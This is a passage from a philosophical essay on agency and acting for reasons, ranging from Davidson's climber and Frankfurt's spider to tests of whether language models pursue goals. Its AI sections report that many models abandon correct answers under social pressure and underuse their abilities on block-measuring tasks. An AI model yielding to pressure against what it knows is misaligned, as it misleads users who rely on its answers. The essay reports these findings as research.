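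Martela's argument depends on Voyager having no other good explanation. Its behaviour is easier to follow if we know that it is trying to find iron, but its engineers can also read the plans and programs it writes, so it is less mysterious than a person. Experiments like Lindsey's could provide better evidence for the third condition, because they test whether changing an internal state changes the behaviour. So far they have mostly done this with concepts and topics, such as a pattern for "bread", which affects what a model writes but is not a goal.

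### Sampling and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet thinks that language models fail at a more basic level. A thermometer's reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but it means something only to the people who use it, so a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, because the thought means something to them. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. He argues that only something that has it can make a commitment, such as a promise it can later recognise as its own and admit to having broken.

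The title of his paper exaggerates his disagreement with List on one point. Both philosophers deny that randomness amounts to choice and think that choice could exist without it. Engineers can set a model to write the most probable piece of text every time, which removes the random draw. Neither philosopher has any reason to think that this setting matters much to whether the model chooses, which suggests that sampling is not the main issue.

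Keshet and List also partly discuss different things. Keshet's main conclusion is that models are not morally responsible. This is compatible with their having free will in List's sense, because List thinks moral responsibility also requires an ability to think about morality. The two do conflict over Keshet's further claim that models do not evaluate reasons or act on them. Keshet thinks that describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals may help us predict it without showing that it has beliefs or goals. List thinks that if we cannot explain the system well in any other way, that is good evidence that it has them.

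In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier puts the dispute in Aristotelian terms by suggesting that "agent" be reserved for something that things can be "up to". On List's view, what a model writes could be up to it if its goals made the difference to what it wrote. Keshet's view rules this out because, on that view, nothing means anything to the model.

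The weakest part of Keshet's argument is his description of how models work. He accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis but doesn't say which physical features would provide it, so his description can't show that a model lacks them. A description of neurons wouldn't reveal them either. He also says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the initial training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, but developers now often add a stage in which they sample answers from the model and reward the better ones. The consequences of the model's own output have then shaped it, though this doesn't give the answers meaning for the model.

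The inserted-word experiment also raises a difficulty for Keshet, who writes that models have no unified point of view from which they endorse or disavow what they produce. Lindsey's models did disavow some words, and their earlier activity affected which ones. Keshet could answer that writing "that was an accident" is not disavowing anything, any more than a thermometer's display is a judgement about the weather. He would be right that one such sentence proves little, since a person who disavows a remark normally also stops defending it and objects if others repeat it.

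The evidence about consequences is mixed but on the whole favours Keshet. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a language model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see the answer and took it to be its own, but not when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. This looks like commitment, although it depended on how the answer was labelled. Wu found that models gave way easily under explicit social pressure. Half of the thirteen models in the main comparison abandoned their choices at least 91% of the time, including models that had correctly rejected a false account of what they had chosen. People give way too, but we would doubt that someone had ever held his positions if he almost always dropped them as soon as anyone pressed him.

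### Ignorance and compulsion in a model

The account of the voluntary that fits dogs but not thermostats requires a being to be able to act on a mistake and to give in to a threat. A model can do something very like acting on a mistake. For example, it might tell a customer that a shop is open because it has read an out-of-date web page. It would give the right answer if it read the correct page, and it can change its advice if the customer points out the error. List would say that the model has a state that plays the part of a false belief, while Keshet would say that it has only produced a false sentence. But even on List's view, not every false sentence comes from ignorance, because a model may get the same question right when someone words it differently.

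Compulsion is less straightforward because the word covers several things. Inserting "bread" is most like physical force, as when someone grabs your hand and signs a cheque with it. The model is right to disown a word it did not produce, but this is no evidence of whether it can act against its will.

Lindsey's strongest interventions come closer to an inner compulsion. When he added a concept with too much force, the model could become consumed by it. In one trial with a milder effect, he added "ocean", and the model denied noticing any added thought but remarked that the ocean was calm. In another, the model began to describe its state as normal, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and broke off to say that this was odd. We can run the same conversation without the added concept to see what the model would otherwise have written, which we can never do with a person. It is therefore reasonable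 to say that something overrode the model's usual behaviour. Whether it also overrode the model's will depends on whether that usual behaviour expresses a will.

The models also had some control over these states, though not much. Lindsey asked them to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. The pattern for aquariums was weaker when he told them not to think about aquariums, but in most models it was still stronger than normal. Telling Opus 4.1 that it would be rewarded for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling it to think about the word.

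A counterpart to duress is much harder to find. Lindsey's model responded to the promise of a reward, but he didn't have to give it anything, and nobody knows what would count as a reward for it outside training. Hudson lied in court because she was afraid that a gang would cut her up. A threat to delete a model may well change what it writes, but that could be only because it was trained on a great deal of text by people who were afraid to die. To call this duress, we would have to show that deletion would be bad for the model.

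## A climber and a spider: agency as acting for reasons

Hudson lied in court because she wanted to avoid being hurt and believed that lying would protect her. For Davidson, a desire and a belief like these make up a reason. Under the rationality condition, an agent must be able to act on such reasons. This condition came to dominate the philosophy of action after Anscombe (1957) and Davidson (1963) both tried to explain action in general by explaining intentional action, though they disagreed about much else.

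### The question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe proposed that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. Suppose a man knocks a cup off a table and we ask him why. If he answers that he saw a face at the window and it made him jump, he has given a cause but not a reason, so he did not knock the cup off intentionally. If he answers that he wanted to annoy his host, he has given a reason, so the action was intentional.

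We can often ask "Why?" again about the answer. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is working the pump to fill a house's water tank, and filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing, and together they show how his aims are connected. His arm may also be casting a moving shadow on some rocks, but if he has not noticed the shadow, he cannot tell us why he is casting it. As Elijah Millgram puts Anscombe's view, to understand the structure of an intentional action is to know the intention with which someone performs it.

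In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes a reason as a belief paired with a pro attitude, which may be a desire, a duty, a taste or a passing whim. A pro attitude need not be a judgement that the action is worth doing. For example, a man may feel a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint, and finally drink it, without ever thinking it a good idea.

Both philosophers took from Aristotle the idea that we can set out a reason as a practical syllogism, an argument whose conclusion favours an action. If you come home in the dark and flick a switch, the syllogism might go like this:

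1. It would be good to have some light in this room.
2. Flicking this switch will light the room.
3. So flicking this switch would be good, at least in that respect.

For Davidson, these steps only set out what, from your point of view, counted in favor of flicking the switch. You need not have gone through them in your head.

The light also alerts the burglar. The syllogism does not explain why you alerted him, since you didn't know he was there, but Davidson counts alerting him and turning on the light as the same action under different descriptions. On this basis, he holds that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what the person did was intentional under some description.

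He applies the test to spilled coffee. Someone who spills her coffee on purpose passes. So does someone who spills it thinking it is tea, because she intentionally emptied the cup, although she did not intentionally spill coffee. If you jog her elbow and make her spill it, she fails, because nothing she did was intentional under any description. The test also explains why mistakes are actions. Strictly speaking, nobody can misread a sign on purpose, but a person who misreads one is intentionally reading it.

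### Having a reason and acting on it

People often have reasons they do not act on. Davidson discusses a driver who raises his arm as he comes to a turning. He knows he ought to signal, so he has a reason to raise it. But suppose he has also just seen a friend on the pavement and wants to wave. He has two reasons for the same movement, and he may have acted on only one. Davidson argues that the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to raise his arm.

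Anscombe rejected this. She thought a reason explains an action by showing its place in a pattern of aims, and that we should not think of the aims as causes. Her difficulty is that signalling and waving both fit the pattern. Her followers could say that we should look at more of the pattern, for instance by asking whether the driver would have raised his arm if the pavement had been empty. But we would ask the same question to find out whether seeing the friend caused him to raise it.

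In full, the standard theory of action says that an event is an intentional action if and only if it meets three requirements.

- The agent has a desire and a belief, or an intention, that makes the event reasonable from the agent's point of view.
- These mental states cause the event.
- They cause it in the right way.

Davidson first thought that having an intention is just having a suitable desire and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of action now disagree, because intentions have a distinct role in planning. For example, you may want to visit both Rome and Athens in May, and believe that you could, without having settled on either. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* points out that the causal theory works with either view of intention. But defenders of the theory still have to explain what it means for an action to be caused in the right way,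 and this has turned out to be its most serious problem.

### The climber's grip

Davidson's own example shows why. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought that he could want this unnerves him so much that his hands shake and the rope slips through them.

His desire and belief make letting go reasonable from his point of view, and they cause his hands to open. But he does not let go intentionally, and most people would say he does not let go at all, because losing his grip is something that happens to him. So reasons can cause the very movement they favour without that movement being an action. Philosophers call the route from his reasons to his hands a deviant causal chain.

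Chisholm had described a different kind of deviance a few years earlier. A man who intends to kill his uncle is driving to the uncle's house when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew acted, since he was driving intentionally, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally. We can explain this by how much the death differed from his plan. This explanation doesn't work for the climber, because he had no detailed plan for opening his hands, and most people have none for such simple movements.

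The problem remains even if an action requires an intention and not just a wish. Suppose the climber has just decided to let go, and his horror at the decision makes his hands shake before he can do it. We also cannot simply rule out causal chains that involve nervousness, since a speaker may grip the lectern intentionally, partly because she is nervous.

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman thought the problem was one for scientists to solve, by discovering how reasons cause movements in normal action. They may well discover this, but to know which processes to study, they would first have to distinguish cases in which someone acted from cases in which someone only slipped, and the theory was supposed to explain that distinction.

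Davidson gave up on stating sufficient conditions for intentional action and came to think that his theory gives only necessary ones. In a 1963 footnote he had looked forward to a full statement of what is sufficient, and in the introduction to his essays he admits that his later paper on the climber contradicts that footnote. The climber example refutes the idea that acting is nothing more than being moved by one's reasons. It does not threaten the rationality condition, because that condition is also only necessary and the climber remains an agent while his hands are slipping.

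### Guidance and powers

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt argued that causal theories are wrong to distinguish an action from a mere movement by what happened beforehand. On such theories, the two might be exactly alike while they are going on, so a person in the middle of doing something could know that she was acting only by knowing how her movement had started. Frankfurt thought the difference lies in the person's relation to the movement while it is taking place, because in an action the movement is under her guidance.

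A person can guide a movement without constant effort. In Frankfurt's example, a driver lets his car coast downhill because he is happy with its speed and direction. He never touches the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to brake or steer if needed. The climber has lost this kind of control. If the man below shouted that his wife was watching, someone who was deliberately letting go might tighten his grip again, but the unnerved climber could not stop the rope from slipping.

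This describes what has gone wrong better than anything in the standard theory. But my pupils widen in the dark and narrow in the light, so something is guiding them, and Frankfurt agrees that it is not me. He therefore needs to explain when a mechanism inside a person guides a movement and when the person does. Hyman faced the same problem with bone marrow, and neither he nor Frankfurt can solve it by saying that the agent guides only the agent's own movements.

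A supporter of the standard theory can also borrow the idea of guidance by requiring that an intention control the movement until it ends. The climber's intention, if he had one, started the slipping but had no further influence on it. Guidance is then part of causing something in the right way, and the disagreement with Frankfurt is about whether guidance always needs an intention. *The Guidance Theory of Action (2021)* finds problems in several recent theories that do without mental causes, and recommends returning to Anscombe, who, like Frankfurt, thought that actions differ from mere movements in themselves.

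Hyman and Rowland Stout blame the problem on a theory of causation that goes back to David Hume, in which causation is only one event regularly following another. Hyman instead thinks of a desire as a disposition, like the solubility of salt. Salt manifests its solubility when it dissolves in water. But if a shopkeeper who knows that a block of salt is soluble snatches it away from a leaking pipe, and it falls and shatters, it shatters because it is soluble without manifesting its solubility. According to the review of Hyman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that an intentional action is the manifestation of a desire. The climber's desire made his hands open, but their opening did not manifest it.

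The reviewer finds this promising but says that Hyman leaves many of the details open. One important missing detail is what the manifestation of a desire looks like. We can tell dissolving from shattering because we know what happens when salt dissolves, independently of the word "soluble". It is much harder to describe the manifestation of a desire without mentioning that the person acted on it. This would not trouble Hyman, because he denies that we can reduce the process to any particular sequence of events. His account therefore explains why the standard theory fails but does not give us a way to decide new cases. Frankfurt's does a little better, since we can at least ask whether a movement would have changed if circumstances had.

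### Velleman's quarrel with a friend

In 1992 the American philosopher David Velleman complained that the standard theory leaves out the agent even when the causal chain is not deviant. He imagined meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks irritate him, he answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that over several weeks his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his answers so sharp. A desire and a belief caused what he said, but he feels that his resentment was speaking, not him.

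Velleman built on an earlier paper in which Frankfurt argued that people, unlike other agents, care which of their desires move them. Someone can disown a desire that moves him, as an addict may hate his craving for a drug. Velleman concluded that ordinary desires and beliefs are not enough to make a person a participant in what he does. He wanted to avoid agent causation, so he looked for an attitude that a person could not disown and that could play the part of the agent. He chose the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

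According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele replies that a desire cannot be the agent because desires don't deliberate or decide, as agents do. He also thinks Velleman confuses taking part badly with not taking part. The man who quarrels with his friend does not know what he is trying to do, and he may wish he were a different sort of person, but he is still the one who says the hurtful things. Mele suggests that the agent in such cases has shrunk but not disappeared.

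Mele is right about the quarrel. The friend would reasonably reject "my resentment said it" as an excuse. Velleman's proposal would not help the standard theory with its other problem either. A climber who badly wants to act in accordance with reasons, and sees that they favour letting go, might be so appalled that his hands shake. Adding another attitude at the start of the causal chain only adds another point at which it can go wrong. Velleman's proposal is better seen as an account of people acting at their best. Mele accepts that this is worth explaining and denies only that a theory of action must explain it.

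### The spider on strings

Frankfurt also asked his readers to imagine a spider walking across the ground, and then a boy making its legs move in much the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. The spider moves its legs only in the first case. This looks just like the difference between a student who raises her arm and one whose arm goes up because a friend tickles him, yet it is hard to believe that the spider has reasons.

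Butterfill, in *Mind and Reality*, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. In a spider's life, there is a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
2. It is the same contrast that we find in human lives.
3. Spiders do not form intentions or deliberate.
4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So intention cannot explain it in human beings either.

The last step claims slightly too much. The contrast between flying and falling is the same for a sparrow as for an aeroplane. Aeroplanes don't flap, so flying can't consist in flapping, but flapping does explain how a sparrow stays up. Similarly, forming intentions might be how people usually guide their movements, even if spiders do it in some other way. This weaker conclusion still casts doubt on the rationality condition, because that condition is a claim about all agents.

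A defender might attack the third step. The reviewer of Hyman's book suggested that something in a spider could play the role of an intention. Perhaps a spider that has felt a fly struggling in its web is in a state that keeps its legs moving until it reaches the fly. But acting for reasons requires more. Anscombe and Davidson both thought that a being with reasons must be able to combine them, as you combine your wish for light with your belief about the switch. Kim Sterelny has argued that we can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour just as well by a drive as by a desire. A hungry spider may run towards anything that shakes the web in a certain way, without representing the fly as food or running as a means of getting it.

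Tyler Burge, in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), extends the argument to much simpler organisms. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs, but it can also drift in a current. Burge thinks that it acts when it swims and not when it drifts, although he does not believe that it perceives anything, let alone wants anything. He counts swimming as action because the whole organism produces the movement by coordinating its parts, and because the movement serves the organism's needs. Digestion also serves my needs, but it is not something I do, as eating is, because only one of my systems carries it out.

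An advantage of Burge's account is that it explains what spiders share with people without giving spiders a mental life they may not have. His paramecium is a less convincing example than the spider, because most people have no firm opinion about whether a single cell does anything. A defender of the rationality condition can therefore deny that the paramecium does anything more easily than they can deny that the spider walks.

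### The wasp that checked her burrow

Many philosophers have thought that insects are not really agents because of a story about a digger wasp. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young and drags it to the edge of her burrow. She leaves it there while she goes inside, as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and goes in to check again. According to the story, she will do this for as long as anyone keeps moving the cricket, and one wasp did it forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's name, *Sphex*, for behaviour that seems intelligent but is really mechanical, and Dennett told the story for thirty years.

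In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source and found it misleading. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony soon saw through the trick. Later observers also got mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp around 1900, Gerard Baerends and Walter Teschner studied related wasps in Europe, and Jane Brockmann carried out the most systematic test.

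| Observer | Wasps | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | First colony | One repeated the check forty times, until Fabre gave up |
| Fabre | Second colony | After two or three repetitions, one dragged the cricket straight in, and her neighbours did so sooner or later |
| The Peckhams | One wasp, on three days | Dragged the prey straight in after four, four and seven repetitions |
| Baerends | A species that hunts caterpillars | Repeated the check up to twenty times, then stopped |
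| Teschner | A related species | Repeated it three or four times at most |
| Brockmann | 31 wasps | Twelve repeated it all fifteen times, ten broke out, and nine gave up or did not finish |

The popular version comes from a 1963 book on the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. His likely source was an encyclopedic work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. In that work, the story of the forty repetitions is immediately followed by the Peckhams' opposite result, which Wooldridge left out.

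The checking may also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. To skip the visit, they would have to learn to turn round somewhere else. Brockmann thought repeating the visit was probably a useful response to prey that gets stuck easily. One of Teschner's wasps had dug her burrow on a steep sandy slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away by itself. On the seventh attempt she seized it by the middle, held it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. Baerends showed that another species looks after several burrows at once, inspects each one and brings more food to the larvae that need it.

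This evidence refutes the claim that digger wasps are completely rigid. It doesn't show that they act for reasons, because an animal may learn to drop a useless step without any idea of why it is useless. But even if accurate, the story would not have been good evidence against their agency, because the experimenter moves the cricket and not the wasp. A person whose keys vanished from the table every time she left the room might look for them forty times, and she would be doing something each time. Keijzer suggests that the story is so gripping because people stop seeing something as an agent when they can control it completely. If he is right, we should be wary of the impression that the wasp is not an agent, because controlling an animal's surroundings is not the same as controlling its movements.

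### Scratching out the eyes of a photograph

Some human actions also seem to lack reasons. In *Arational Actions* (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse described Jane, who, in a wave of hatred for Joan, tears at Joan's photograph with her nails and gouges out the eyes. Jane does this intentionally, but not to achieve anything, and she does not believe that it will hurt Joan. She does it because she is in the grip of an emotion. Hursthouse gives many milder examples, such as jumping for joy.

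Davidson's answer is that when people say they did something for no reason, they usually mean that they had no *further* reason, beyond wanting to do it. Anscombe similarly allowed "for no particular reason" as an answer to her question "Why?", just as "none" answers the question of how much money you have in your pocket. On this view, Jane wanted to scratch out the eyes, believed that she was doing so, and therefore acted for a reason.

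But this answer conflicts with Davidson's claim, on the first page of the same paper, that we can't explain an action just by saying that it appealed to someone. We must also say what about the action appealed to them. If Jane only wanted to scratch out the eyes, we haven't said what appealed to her about it. Davidson can count her as acting for a reason only by allowing reasons that explain almost nothing, which makes the claim that people always act for reasons true but nearly empty.

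Hursthouse's examples therefore refute the claim that every intentional action has a reason in the full sense, but not the rationality condition. Jane can act for reasons and will probably do so once she calms down. Only an agent that can never act for a reason would refute the condition, so the spider is the more important example.

The condition also allows for actions done without thinking. A cook who absent-mindedly adds sage to a stew may not have thought about the flavour. Davidson required only that the cook would have reasoned in favour of adding it if he had been aware of his attitudes at the time.

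### Davidson on a barking dog

Davidson would have denied that the spider has reasons, and he would have said the same of a dog. In his example from *Rational Animals* (1982), a dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog barks up at the oak, and we naturally say it believes the cat is in that tree. But the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asked whether the dog also believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight. He thought we have no way to answer such questions about a creature that cannot speak.

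This shows at most that a dog's beliefs are less definite than ours, so he added a more ambitious argument.

1. To have any beliefs, a creature must be capable of surprise.
2. Surprise requires noticing that what one believed was false.
3. To notice this, a creature must have the concept of a belief, which can be true or false.
4. A creature can get this concept only by communicating with others in a language.
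5. So a creature without a language has no beliefs.

Someone who thinks she has a coin in her pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised in Davidson's sense, because she sees that she was wrong. The second step is the doubtful one. When the dog sees the cat in the maple, it stops barking at the oak and runs across. It has corrected a mistake, but it is not obvious why it must also think of the mistake *as* a mistake, just as it need not think of its legs as legs to run on them. Davidson could reply that without that thought, the dog has only changed its behaviour and had no belief to correct. On the rival view, however, we may credit an animal with beliefs when they best explain its behaviour, and a dog that changes trees when it sees the cat is a good candidate for having them.

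If Davidson's argument succeeded, it would also imply that babies do not act intentionally, though they reach for toys and push away spoons well before they can talk. Davidson could accept this. But a baby who pushes away a spoon is doing something that she does not do when her father moves her hand. So even if thought requires language, we still need to explain the difference between the spider walking and the spider being moved by strings.

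### Korsgaard's two kinds of self-government

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard defends the link between agency and reason differently. She starts from the idea that an action needs an author. If a movement comes from some force in me, such as my strongest impulse, then I as a whole have not produced it. People can reflect on their impulses and ask whether to act on them, so they need some principle for deciding. Following Kant, Korsgaard argues that the principles of practical reason unify a person into someone who can act. These principles require us to take the means to our ends and to act only on reasons that we could accept as universal laws. On her view, we make ourselves into agents by acting on principles, rather than existing as agents first and then choosing whether to be rational.

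Korsgaard holds that nonrational animals can act too, because they also have principles, namely their instincts. An instinct settles what an animal will do when it perceives food or danger. Because the instinct is part of the animal's own nature, the movement belongs to the animal, and the animal is in a sense governing itself. But it can't step back and ask whether its instinct gives it a good reason. People can, so they have to choose the principles that unify them, while a spider has its principles by instinct.

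One objection to Korsgaard is that people often act irrationally. Davidson describes someone who does one thing while judging that another would be better, all things considered. Such a person has a reason for what he does but no reason for ignoring his better reason, and he still acts. Korsgaard can answer that principles may unify an action more or less well, just as a house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. This answer is reasonable, but it makes agency a matter of degree, and a person who acts against his own judgement seems no less the agent of what he does.

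David Enoch objected in 2006 that nobody has to care about being an agent in Korsgaard's sense. Someone could decide to be a "shmagent", a being that does things without aiming to constitute itself. Enoch was challenging the hope of deriving morality from the nature of action, and Korsgaard could still be right about what human action is even if that hope fails. Although she is one of the most ambitious defenders of the link between action and reason, she does not apply the rationality condition to every agent, and she thinks that spiders act.

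### Reasons as the mark of one kind of agent

Defenders of the rationality condition could keep it as a claim about all agents by denying that the spider is one. They would then need another word for what the spider does when it walks but not when the boy pulls the strings, and that word would cover most of what people wanted "agency" to cover. The spider is also a clearer case than the imagined creature that sleepwalks all its life, because a spider can break off halfway to a fly when a shadow passes, while that creature could never stop itself.

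The condition is more plausible as a claim about intentional agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading the standard theory this way, as an account of one especially interesting kind of agency that leaves room for simpler kinds. Its entry on action distinguishes several levels, rising from involuntary behaviour through the purposeful activity of Frankfurt's spider and intentional action to the self-directed actions of people who reflect on what they want. The theory's founders would give up little by accepting this narrower reading. Davidson opened his paper on agency by asking which events in the life of a *person* are actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* add that Anscombe did not use the word "agency" in *Intention*, and that Davidson always assumed that agency is essentially intentional action.

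The narrower claim still matters, because we can ask Hudson why she lied, tell her that the gang has left the courtroom, and perhaps change her mind. Her lie depended on a belief that we can show to be false. We can't do this with a spider. But even for beings that have reasons, acting takes more than being moved by them. The climber had a reason to let go, and for a moment he had less control over his hands than a spider has over its legs. So if someone proved that a machine had no beliefs or desires, it could not act for reasons, but it might still be able to do some of what a spider does.

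## A mouse, a thermostat and a language model: testing machines for reasons

Hudson would probably have told the truth if she had thought that lying would not protect her, and we can use the same kind of test on things that cannot talk. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses it to define agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing what to do, if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change the price if it learns that its customers have become more careful with money. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. By this definition only the firm is an agent, even if both are now perfectly suited to the results they produce.

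### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can steer left or right, but there is ice on the floor and it sometimes slides the opposite way. In a variant of their example with slightly different numbers, the mouse arrives where it steers with probability 0.8, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse can get the cheese by arriving where it steers or by slipping, so its chances are:

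- steering right: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74
- steering left: (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.26

A mouse that wants cheese will steer right. If we change the ice so that it reverses the mouse's steering with probability 0.8, the chances of reaching the cheese by steering left and by steering right swap. A mouse that has learned about the new ice will then steer left, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right will still turn right. Before the change, the two mice moved in the same way, so we could not have told them apart by watching.

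The real mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, for instance by running the course many times. If we changed the ice for a single run without warning, the mouse would steer the wrong way, but that would only show that it did not know about the change.

We can test what the mouse is after by giving it cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about reaching the right-hand square only as a means to the cheese. We can also check that its steering is a choice and not a reflex. The smell of cheese may make its nose twitch by reflex, and this will happen even if twitching changes nothing. But if steering had no effect on where the mouse went, it would have no reason to steer differently when we moved the cheese.

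The definition can also help with Davidson's climber, if we read it carefully. If he had known that the other man was safely tied to a second rope, he would not have been tempted to let go, the temptation would not have unnerved him, and his hands would not have slipped. So even his slipping depended on what it would lead to. But suppose some odd device made gripping harder release the rope. A man deliberately getting rid of the weight would have gripped harder, whereas the unnerved climber's hands would still have shaken and loosened. For someone to be acting for a reason, then, their behaviour must change to whatever would now achieve the goal, not just change in some way.

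Kenton and colleagues prove that the method identifies agents correctly, but only under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best option available. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the method wrongly treats them as one agent. The result also depends on which features of the situation we include in the model. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk round his garden.

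### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

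They say much the same about programs that learn by reinforcement, a kind of trial and error in which the program receives numerical rewards. Engineers usually freeze such a program's settings when training ends. Training in a different environment would have produced a different program, but the frozen program generally won't adapt to a new one.

This is consistent because the thermostat alone and the thermostat with its designers are different systems. But including the designers makes the test very easy to pass. If nails were made of glass, toolmakers would make softer hammers, so a hammer together with its makers also counts as an agent. Even the rock in the pipe passes if a plumber chose it to fit. In these cases it is more natural to call the designer or plumber the agent and the object something they used.

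Kenton and colleagues draw a different lesson, that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This fits spiders better than thermostats. Nobody designed the spider, so we cannot say that its designer is the real agent. Its responses suit its needs because spiders with less suitable responses left fewer descendants. MacDermott and colleagues use a classification of Dennett's to separate the ways in which such a fit can come about:

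- *Darwinian* agents adapt by evolution, as when a species grows warmer fur over many generations.
- *Skinnerian* agents adapt by experience, like the digger wasps that stopped checking their burrows after a few repetitions.
- *Popperian* agents adapt by planning, so they can reject a bad idea without trying it.
- *Gregorian* agents also learn from others.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a rival account that considers only the finished machine, not how it was created. We look for a consistent way to interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a mathematical description of a problem in which something must act without seeing the whole situation. This avoids having to decide whether the designer counts, but some strange cases qualify. Even a machine that has no outputs, and so cannot affect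 anything, can have a consistent interpretation on which it acts.

MacDermott and colleagues place a language model at the Gregorian level, since people can teach it some things in the prompt. It resembles the thermostat in that its settings normally stay fixed while people use it. But if it controls a heater and we tell it that the heater now cools, it can respond by leaving the heater off in a cold room, without first being redesigned. Like the mouse, it has to be told about the change or see its effects.

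### Measuring blocks

The mouse test can show that a system pursues a goal, but not how fully it uses its abilities to do so. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured this for language models with a given goal in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. A model may do a task badly because it lacks the necessary skills or because it does not fully use them. To distinguish these cases, the researchers tested each skill separately and calculated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully.

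In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. The sensible approach was to measure each block several times. The score was:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

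For example, suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the model measures well enough to reach 17 but reaches only 16. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task thirty times for each number of blocks. Most of the models did not get a full score. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a harder version, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers without taking any more.

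Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. They did well even in a task where the researchers sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which arrangement to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it", but still fell well short of what it could have done.

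Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that measures only once may score low because it is balancing the user's goal against brevity. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they tested only goals stated in the prompt. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

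More importantly, the score measures how fully a system uses its abilities to reach an assumed goal, not whether the system is an agent. A lazy student who checks nothing is still an agent. A pocket calculator does each step of a long sum as well as it would do that step alone, so it would presumably get a full score, but few people think it is trying to get the sum right.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is closer to the mouse test, because the researchers changed the environment and observed how the agent responded. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, as turning a maze on its side would, and with tasks in which it had to achieve one thing as a means to another. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, much as an empty box that smells of cheese might attract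 a mouse. The agent's success with the changes and tasks is good evidence that it was pursuing its goal and not just repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Its response to the cues is only weak evidence against this, since people pursuing a goal can also be distracted, for example by a shop they hadn't planned to visit.

### A pet parrot or something else

All these tests give the model a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead looked for preferences that nobody had deliberately given the models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

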